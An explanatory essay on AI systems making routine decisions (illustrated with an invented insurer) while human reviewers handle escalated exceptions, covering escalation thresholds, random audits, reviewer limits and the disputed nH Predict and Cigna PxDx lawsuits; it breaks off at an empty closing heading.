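# Leadership and accountability when AI makes the routine decisions and humans review only the exceptions

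## How the work is divided between the AI and its human reviewers

Many organizations make the same kinds of decisions thousands of times a month. Insurers settle claims, shops refund purchases, and software companies accept or reject code changes. Until recently, employees made most of these decisions. In some organizations an AI system now makes most of them, and people step in only when the system flags a case, a customer appeals, or something has gone wrong. This saves the organization time and wages, but its leaders have to answer for many decisions that nobody on their staff has looked at.

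A routine decision is a frequent decision of a known type, which the AI may make without a person. It can still matter a great deal to the customer, for example when the AI refuses a claim for a burnt-out kitchen. The people who remain in the process are last-resort reviewers, who see a case only after the AI has decided it or proposed a decision, and can approve or change the result. An override is a reviewer's decision that replaces the AI's, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases that are overridden.

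### One claim from arrival to appeal

In this invented example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims a month, and its AI decides all of them. The AI gets 2,000 of these decisions (2%) wrong by paying for something the policy excludes, refusing something the policy covers, or getting the sum wrong. It escalates 5,000 claims to five reviewers, who each have 120 hours for the work, or 600 hours in total. The other 95,000 decisions take effect without a person having read the file.

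Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The AI compares the claim with the policy and decides whether to pay in full, pay in part or refuse. For most claims, the payment or refusal letter goes out at once. Other claims go to a human reviewer first, either because a rule requires it (for example, for every claim above a certain sum) or because the AI's estimate of its certainty is low. The reviewer finds the claim in a queue, with the documents and the AI's proposed decision, and approves or overrides the proposal. A customer who disagrees can appeal, and a person then reviews the claim even if nobody saw it the first time. By then the decision has taken effect, and the customer may have paid the plumber out of savings.

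Escalation means sending a case from the AI to a human by any of these routes. The better the rules and the AI's uncertainty estimates identify wrong decisions, the more of the insurer's 2,000 wrong decisions will be among the 5,000 escalated claims.

Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, sorts decisions in a similar way in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. He would let AI settle matters that follow fixed rules, such as routing parcels. A person would review exceptions the AI flags, such as an unusual return. A person would also make the final decision where law, regulation or ethics requires it. Leiva added that the company must name the person responsible, and that this person must be able to stop the process without suffering for it.

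### Approval and monitoring

Companies often say such a process has a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements. Under approval, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. Under monitoring, which many call "human on the loop", the AI acts while a person watches and can step in.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from monitoring by the human's causal role, in effect asking what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision is made, the human is a "gate" and the arrangement is approval. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the human is a "switch", able to redirect the process but not needed for it, and the arrangement is monitoring. A compulsory signature is therefore approval even if the signatory barely glances at the page, and a fixed period for vetoing a decision is monitoring even if the reviewer reads every word.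 The distinction also matters legally, because European rules on automated decisions and on AI call for different kinds of human involvement.

The insurer uses both arrangements. If all five reviewers were ill for a week, customers with escalated claims would have to wait, while the other claims would proceed as before. Baum and Laux allow for such mixtures because the answer depends on the process in question. Their example is a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route by itself.

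Monitoring also differs by when it happens. Someone who watches the AI's decisions live can stop one before it takes effect, while someone who reads the logs each week can only change how the AI treats later cases. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as a cap on what the AI may pay out alone, and revise them based on results. Only live monitoring could save an individual customer from a mistake in the insurer's 95,000 unescalated claims, and five people with their own queue are unlikely to provide it. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable where AI agents act too fast for anyone to follow, but they leave the full argument to later work.

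Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as designated people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its operation creates a risk. They can intervene by correcting one output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else or having developers retrain the system. The paper's test of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. On this definition, the insurer would have to show that customers suffer fewer or smaller wrongs because of its five reviewers. Having reviewers at the right place in the process is not enough to prove that it oversees its AI.

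Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Reviewers correct single cases in real time, developers look for patterns across many cases and adjust the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. People in different layers have to communicate, because a reviewer who keeps seeing the same error can correct each case but usually cannot fix the AI. Gaube and colleagues warn most strongly against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

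Companies may move from approving AI agents' decisions to monitoring them as they gain confidence in the agents. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there sign off on transactions initiated by its internal agents, under criteria such as legal review and regulation. As trust grows, Cognizant lets the agents decide more on their own. In some cases, a second agent checks the first one's work and decides whether a human must step in.

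### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

When a decision turns out wrong, people ask who is responsible, which may mean several things. Suppose the AI proposes to refuse the burst-pipe claim and a reviewer approves the refusal, but the policy covered the damage.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. The reviewer owes an explanation to the head of claims, who owes one to the board, and the company may owe one to a regulator. A person is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it. On most accounts, she must have had control over the act and known what it involved. The reviewer could have changed the refusal, so she had some control. Whether she knew enough depends on what was in the file and how long she had to read it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair the harm. The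 insurer may owe the customer the money even if no employee was to blame.

The head of claims can be accountable for the 95,000 decisions that no one read, even though she could not have known about a fault in any particular one. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame for a harm.

### Taylor's exception principle

The idea of showing managers only what departs from the norm is more than a century old. The American engineer Frederick Taylor called it the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1903), a treatise on running factories. He described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials or stamps every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business. Today this would be called rubber-stamping, or approving cases without judging them independently.

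Taylor wanted the manager to receive only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or with set standards. An assistant would go through these first and point out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager could then see how the whole business was doing within minutes, and have time left for broad policy and for studying the character and fitness of the important people under him.

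An organization that lets AI settle its ordinary cases applies the same principle to single decisions, but it can easily lose parts of Taylor's design. His manager saw a summary of every part of the business, whereas a last-resort reviewer sees a queue of individual cases and may know nothing about the rest. Taylor's assistant was not one of the workers whose results were reported, but at the insurer, the system that decides the claims also selects many of those that a human will check. A wrong decision made with full confidence does not prompt it to escalate the claim.

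Taylor expected management by exception to need a large staff of supervisors and clerks to set the standards and prepare the comparisons. In the same work he compared three large, successful companies and counted about one "non-producer" (his term for staff such as managers, clerks, foremen and salesmen) for every six or seven manual workers. A badly managed firm in the same trade had one for about every eleven. Four companies that he chose himself are weak evidence, and ratios for factory workers may not apply to software. Still, an insurer that keeps five reviewers but has nobody to study the other 95,000 decisions has adopted only part of his scheme.

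### How far organizations have come

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered between May 4 and June 8, 2026. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organizations were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

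These numbers are employees' unaudited reports about their employers, and they do not measure how many decisions an AI makes alone. For example, a company that requires a person to sign off on every step an agent takes could still truthfully report that it is scaling agents.

The shares are much lower within any one function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents to the same survey report scaled agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. More than a third of respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, so the figures for an average company are probably even lower. Effects on staffing are also modest so far. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% of respondents at organizations using AI report that it contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with the 32%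 who had expected this in the 2025 survey.

Few whole organizations have AI make the ordinary decisions and humans see only the exceptions. Some are reorganizing in that direction. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the payments company Block is among them, and that its finance chief expects agents to appear on companies' organization charts. Most current examples are single departments. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, a chatbot at Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, and Ingka retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers.

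In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its AI customer service assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The announcement, which FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces, said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven and were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

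All of these are Klarna's own measurements. Newspapers have often repeated them, including The Star in *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), but that doesn't verify them. The measures are also indirect. Fewer repeat inquiries may mean that more customers got a correct answer the first time, or that more of them gave up. A conversation also may not involve a decision, since many customers may only have asked when a payment was due.

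The accounts in the prospectus that Klarna filed before listing its shares in New York allow a partial check. Fintech Takes pointed out that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and then to $203 million in 2024. The first drop, of about 16%, came before the assistant existed, and the second, of about 15%, came in the year it launched. The accounts are evidence that Klarna spent less, but not that the assistant was the reason, because costs were already falling at much the same pace. The assistant may still have kept the decline going when it would otherwise have slowed.

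In May 2025 Klarna partly turned back to human staff. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organizing the work and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). This admission goes against the company's interest, which makes it more believable than Klarna's launch figures, though he did not say how much quality had fallen. The correction was small. According to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which relayed the Bloomberg interview, the new programme of remote human agents had only two people in it at the time. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first", and CX Dive reported that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries.

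In November 2025 Siemiatkowski raised Klarna's claims for the assistant, saying it did the work of 853 full-time agents and putting the savings at about $60 million, as CXM (2025) reported. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna stated that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, but that total is weak evidence of what changed in customer service. The company stopped most hiring outside engineering in 2023, before the assistant's launch, and does not replace many of those who leave, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Much of its human customer service also comes from outside contractors, whom a count of employees would normally leave out.

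According to Mezha's account of the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to speak to a person if they want to. Under that rule, a case can reach a human because the customer asks, even when the AI hasn't flagged its answer as uncertain.

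## Which decisions are sent to a human

An organization can send a case to a human when a fixed rule requires it, when the AI's confidence is low, when a customer appeals, or at random. These methods catch different mistakes, so an organization that relies on only one will miss some.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends every case with a given feature, such as a certain sum at stake, to a person. GitLab, a company that makes tools for software developers, advises sorting work by its stakes and by how easily someone can undo a mistake. It says people should keep decisions that are hard to reverse, have serious consequences, depend on values and context, or directly affect people, as hiring does. An AI agent can take work whose output is easy to check and whose mistakes do little harm. GitLab compares this to spaceflight, where engineers decide long before launch which choices the craft may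 make by itself and which must wait for people on the ground. Because AI systems improve quickly, it suggests revisiting the division on a schedule, for example every quarter. GitLab offers no measurements of how well its advice works.

Besides large claims, the insurer could require a human to review every claim that involves an injury and every refusal for suspected fraud. A rule for irreversible decisions is harder to write, because a decision the insurer can reverse may still do lasting harm to the claimant. The insurer can easily reverse a wrongful refusal by paying later, while money it paid by mistake may be gone. But a family that spent January without heating because of a refusal has already been harmed, even if the insurer pays in March.

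Fixed rules are easy for an outsider to check, and they work even when the AI assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. But a rule that sends every claim above a set amount to a human will send simple claims along with difficult ones, and a fraudster who learns the limit can keep a false claim just below it.

### When a review is worth its cost

The alternative is to escalate a claim when the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how often reviewers miss the AI's errors and how often they replace its correct decisions with wrong ones.

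Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong about a claim and L the cost of a wrong decision. Without a review, the expected cost is p·L. A review costs c, mainly for the reviewer's time. If the AI was wrong, the reviewer corrects the error with probability d, which leaves an expected cost of p·(1−d)·L. If the AI was right, the reviewer spoils the decision with probability f, which adds (1−p)·f·L. The review is worth having if

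p·L > p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·L + c

Subtracting p·(1−d)·L from both sides gives the escalation rule:

p·d·L > (1−p)·f·L + c

The left side is the expected saving from corrected errors. The right side is the expected loss from spoiled decisions, plus the price of the review. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the insurer should escalate:

p > (f·L + c) / ((d + f)·L)

Suppose the insurer's reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see (d = 0.6) and spoil 5% of the right decisions (f = 0.05), a wrong decision costs $2,000, and a review costs $12. The threshold is 112/1,300, or about 8.6%. If a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, a review saves an expected $240 and costs $92 ($80 in spoiled decisions and $12 for the review). If the chance is 2%, the average across the insurer's claims, a review saves $24 and costs $110. Reviewing every claim would therefore leave this insurer worse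 off, even if it had enough staff.

The threshold falls as the stakes rise, but never below f/(d + f), or 7.7%. It is about 17% for a mistake that costs $200 and 7.8% for one that costs $20,000. The limit exists because a reviewer who spoils a right decision does more damage when the claim is larger, in proportion to its size. This is a problem for the fixed rule about large sums. If the AI is wrong about 2% of large claims, sending them all to a person pays only if reviewers spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the right decisions among them. Reviewers may well manage that if they get more time for large claims, but the insurer would have to check.

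The calculation also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If an insurer counted a wrongful refusal as a $4,000 loss and a wrongful payment as a $2,000 loss, the threshold for claims that the AI proposes to refuse would fall to about 4.5%. The formula also leaves out some reasons for a review, such as a legal duty to have a person decide.

The rule is based on the reject option, which lets a machine decline to answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with studying the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. In Chow's rule, rejecting a case has a fixed cost, and the machine should reject whenever its chance of error is greater than that cost divided by the cost of an error. If the insurer's reviewers were perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), its rule would be the same as Chow's, and the threshold would be c/L, or 0.6%, instead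 of 8.6%. Almost all of the difference comes from the 5% of correct decisions that the reviewers change to wrong ones. If they changed none of these and still caught only 60% of the errors, the threshold would be 1%.

### AI systems that learn when to defer

The rule so far uses the same d and f for every claim, but reviewers are better at some claims than at others. Suppose the AI estimates a 15% chance that it is wrong about whether a ceiling stain came from a burst pipe, which the policy covers, or from years of damp, which it doesn't. A reviewer working from photographs could correct only 20% of such errors. A review would therefore save an expected $60 and cost $97, so the claim should stay with the AI. Another claim has only a 10% chance of error, but the difficulty is a handwritten invoice, and a reviewer would correct 90% of the errors. That review would save an expected $180 and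 cost $102. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would rank these two claims in the wrong order.

Computer scientists have developed a method called learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases both what to decide and when to leave the decision to someone else. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with introducing the version that includes the human expert's decisions in the loss the system learns to minimize. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), a case should go to the expert when it is "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert"; ambiguity alone is not enough. The paper's method reweights the probabilities of the possible answers according to how the expert would do on them, then applies a version of Chow's rule to the reweighted probabilities.

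To learn whom to trust with which cases, a system needs examples of reviewers' decisions, including on cases it would normally settle alone. Those examples cost money, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) looks for ways to train such systems with fewer queries to experts. According to the paper, most earlier studies assumed that the cost of relying on each expert was known in advance or easy to find out. Reviewers also gain experience, get tired and are replaced, so what a system learned about them last year may be wrong today. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

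Learning to defer helps the system choose which cases to send to a human from among those it has some reason to doubt. It can't help much with kinds of claims that are missing from the training records or wrong in them, because the system can't learn from those records to send such claims to a human.

### Economic models of escalation

Economists have studied the same arrangement among people. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) set out the standard model, in which workers encounter some common problems and some rare ones. Learning to solve a type of problem takes effort, asking for help takes up the helper's time, and nobody can tell in advance who will know the answer. Under these assumptions, the most efficient arrangement is for most workers to learn the common problems and for a smaller group of specialists to learn the rare ones. A worker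 who can't solve a problem passes it up the hierarchy, and it keeps moving up until it reaches someone who can.

The model predicts that workers in such a hierarchy will learn less and pass more problems up if communication becomes easier. It also predicts that they will solve more problems themselves and consult specialists less often if knowledge becomes easier to acquire.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of this type. Computing power can run AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge and can either work autonomously or only advise people. The model predicts that a basic autonomous AI will take over routine work, and people will move towards solving the problems it can't. An advanced one will move people towards routine work, because it is better than most of them at the hard problems. In the model, autonomous AI mainly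 benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable most, though total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

The insurer is organized as if its AI were basic in this sense. Sending hard claims to human reviewers makes sense only while they handle them better than the AI does, and the insurer should expect them to lose that advantage on some types of claim before others. In the escalation rule, d falls as the remaining errors become harder for a person to spot, and the threshold rises.

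Both models also assume that a worker or AI agent knows when it lacks the answer. Garicano's workers sometimes fail to solve a problem, but they never confidently hand in a wrong solution. Such confident errors are the main weakness of a system that relies on the AI's own doubt to decide what to escalate.

### Confident errors and random audits

Of the insurer's 2,000 wrong decisions a month, 1,000 are among the 5,000 claims that reach reviewers. Escalation is good at selecting likely errors, since the decision is wrong in one in five escalated claims, compared with about one in 95 of the rest. But so many claims aren't escalated that they contain the other 1,000 errors, which no reviewer sees.

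Some of these errors would occur even if the AI estimated its own reliability perfectly. If it correctly estimates that each of its decisions on 10,000 claims has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, and escalating all 10,000 to find them would do more harm than good. Overconfidence is more worrying. Suppose the insurer changes the wording of its policy, and the AI misreads the new clause and refuses every burst-pipe claim under it with near certainty. Each refusal looks like an ordinary decision, so none is escalated unless a fixed rule covers it.

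For claims that reviewers read, the insurer can test the AI's estimates of the chance of error. The estimates are well calibrated if, among claims with a stated 10% chance of error, about one in ten is wrong. Nobody reads the claims below the threshold, so the insurer has no results to compare with the estimates on the claims where it relies on them most.

A random audit fills this gap. Each month the insurer picks, say, 1,000 of the 95,000 unescalated claims at random, and experienced staff work out the right decision for each. If they find 10 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate is 1%, or about 950 errors in all 95,000 claims. This estimate is rough because samples vary by chance. If the 95,000 claims contained 1,000 errors, about 19 out of 20 such samples would include between 5 and 17 of them, giving estimates of roughly 500 to 1,600. To halve the uncertainty, the insurer has to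 audit four times as many claims. A sample of 4,000 would narrow the range to about 700 to 1,300.

The auditors have to be much more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If the insurer's reviewers checked the sample of 1,000 as part of their normal work, they would catch about 6 of the 10 or 11 real errors and wrongly override about 50 correct decisions. The insurer would then estimate an error rate of 5.6%, or about 5,300 errors instead of 1,000. One remedy is to have two people judge each claim separately and a third settle their disagreements, which costs more than $12 per claim.

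Auditing randomly chosen claims is worthwhile because of what the insurer learns, even though the escalation rule wouldn't justify reviewing any one of them. If auditors notice that several wrong decisions concern burst pipes under the new wording, developers can correct the AI, or a manager can add a fixed rule that sends all such claims to a person. Either step affects thousands of later claims. Random selection matters because any other method, such as letting the AI suggest which claims to audit, could leave out the very errors the audit is meant to find. Auditors can still draw extra claims from groups they are suspicious of, provided they allow for this when they calculate the overall error rate.

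### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuit

An insurance customer who appeals can add facts that aren't in the file, such as that a pipe burst overnight. But a customer who was overpaid has no reason to complain, and one whose claim the insurer wrongly refused may not realize the mistake or may be too ill to argue.

A central question in a Minnesota lawsuit is how much appeals can reveal about the original decisions. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies offer as an alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for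 care after a hospital stay. They say the program predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. They also allege that the company set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined employees who deviated from the predictions.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home that July, while he was still relearning to balance, and rejected his appeal. The family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

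The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, and they call this the program's "error rate". They make the claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it at first hand. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, that UnitedHealth counted on this, and that it told employees to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won an appeal on September 27, 2023, but according to the complaint she had received a second denial the day before.

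UnitedHealth denies these allegations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes a company statement that coverage decisions "are only made by medical directors – not by AI". The company also denied the 90% figure in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, and said the figure appeared to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. It added that the court has not certified the case as a class action, which the plaintiffs would need to represent other patients.

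No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Patients must normally exhaust their appeals before they can sue. Tunheim waived this requirement because he found that the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile, as Snowbeck reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

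The latest substantive ruling is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from March 9. A magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The company had objected that one of the plaintiffs' questions rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the judge left that dispute for a later stage. The entries after March in Georgetown Law's case list, which runs to September 18, 2026, are procedural.

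The plaintiffs' two percentages are weak evidence. The 0.2% comes from a study of 2021 plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives a far higher appeal rate for Medicare Advantage. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of care in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

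The 90% also covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so even if it is accurate, it can't be an error rate for all denials. According to KFF, appeals overturned about 9% of all denials in 2024, and nobody appealed 88.5% of them. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. The true share is probably well inside that range, since people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but very sick people with a strong case may not manage to. KFF adds that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked some paperwork. Reversal rates also vary by type of insurance, and in 2025 they were about 67% in Medicare Advantage but 43% in the federally run marketplace, according to MedCity News (2026).

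The closest independent evidence on naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, comes from the US health department's inspector general. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Across 19 insurance organizations, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. They reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that appeals usually succeed, and the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. But the review covered requests for admission, while most of the named plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth ended a stay too early. The review's summary of findings also doesn't mention nH Predict. Nearly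 all appealed denials by other contractors and insurers were also reversed, so the reversals alone can't show that an algorithm was to blame.

The insurer in the example would learn just as little from appeals. Even if all 1,000 of its unseen errors were wrongful refusals, and customers appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%, only about 115 of those errors would reach a person. The insurer would have to include unappealed refusals in its random audits to find out how many were wrong.

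## How much a reviewer can check in the time available

The insurer's five reviewers have 600 hours a month, or 36,000 minutes, for 5,000 escalated claims, which is 7.2 minutes per claim. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read the documents and the relevant part of the policy, compare them with the AI's proposed decision, and record a result. Some claims take much longer than others. If one in ten needs half an hour, those 500 claims take 15,000 minutes, leaving less than five minutes for each of the other 4,500.

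### How many errors the review removes

Of the 5,000 escalated claims, the AI has decided 1,000 wrongly and 4,000 rightly. If the reviewers correct 60% of the errors, they fix 600. If they also change 5% of the right decisions to wrong ones, they create 200 new errors. The net gain is 400, so the insurer's total falls from 2,000 wrong decisions a month to 1,600. The gain shrinks quickly if reviewers in a hurry catch fewer errors and still spoil 5% of the right decisions:

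| Share of errors corrected | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left in total | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 200 | 2,000 − 600 + 200 = 1,600 | 16% |
| 30% | 300 | 200 | 2,000 − 300 + 200 = 1,900 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 2,000 − 200 + 200 = 2,000 | 8% |

At 20%, the reviewers still override 400 decisions a month, but half of their overrides are mistakes. At $12 a review, the insurer pays $60,000 a month and ends up with as many errors as before. The queue holds four right decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if reviewers correct wrong decisions at more than four times the rate at which they overturn right ones.

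A manager can't judge how well the review is working from the override rate alone. Reviewers who corrected 40% of the errors and introduced no new ones would also have an override rate of 8%, but they would remove 400 errors instead of none. To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to include reviewed claims in its random audits.

A better AI would make the reviewers less useful. Suppose the AI improves and the queue of 5,000 decisions contains only 500 errors. Reviewers with the same skill would fix 300 of them and wrongly overturn 225 of the 4,500 correct decisions, for a net gain of 75.

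### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, appear to have taken far less than 7.2 minutes on some claims. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna documents from 2022. According to the documents, the company's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 36,000 hours at 7.2 minutes each.

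PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness, and a computer flags claims that don't match. The system is much simpler than modern AI but divides the work in a similar way. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

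Former executives said that a denial processed in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. Batch signing made it cheap to refuse them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a full review cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing those claims that way would have cost more than the refusals saved.

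Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients go that far. In one document, Cigna expected 5% to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect payment, not care. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, and in its answer to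 the complaint Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". But Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, which came from Cigna's own spreadsheet. The 1.2 seconds are good evidence that the doctors did not judge each case independently, but they don't show how many denials were wrong, since the policy may exclude a claim that doesn't match the list.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits at the end of March 2025 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He let three of the plaintiffs proceed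 with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interest of the plan's members). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna's own rules call for a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

One of the three left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court has not yet ruled on that request or on whether Cigna broke the law.

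### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss a rare kind of error. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

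People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and answer sooner. In a later experiment, volunteers who were allowed to correct their last answer caught mistakes, which shows that some misses are hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the pictures and attributed the misses mainly to lost attention. Training does not remove the problem, which researchers have also found in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

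One in five decisions in the insurer's queue is wrong, but particular kinds of error may still be rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, the insurer's reviewers may be good at noticing wrong sums, which they see every day, but overlook a misread clause that comes up once in a thousand claims.

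It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading documents or code. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening, where the image stays until the expert moves on, from older experiments on vigilance, where the signal disappeared after a moment. A claims file or a code change also stays on the screen, so its reader can also stop looking too early. But a tool in a picture is visible, whereas an error in a claim may be apparent only when someone compares the invoice with an exclusion in the policy. A reviewer also sees the AI's proposed answer, which creates the separate problem of automation bias. Reviewers of documents and code probably also miss a larger share of errors when those errors are rare, but the percentages from visual search can't be used to predict how large that share is.

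The effect is hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. In that remedy, the researchers inserted short periods in which targets were common and told participants whether their answers were right. It also led to more false alarms.

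The insurer could similarly try planting claims with known errors in the queue. If this made its reviewers wrongly change 8% of correct decisions instead of 5%, they would create 120 more errors a month and would have to correct 72% of the real errors instead of 60% to make up for them. Planting cases may also be no better than adding a second reviewer, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

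### When AI output grows faster than review

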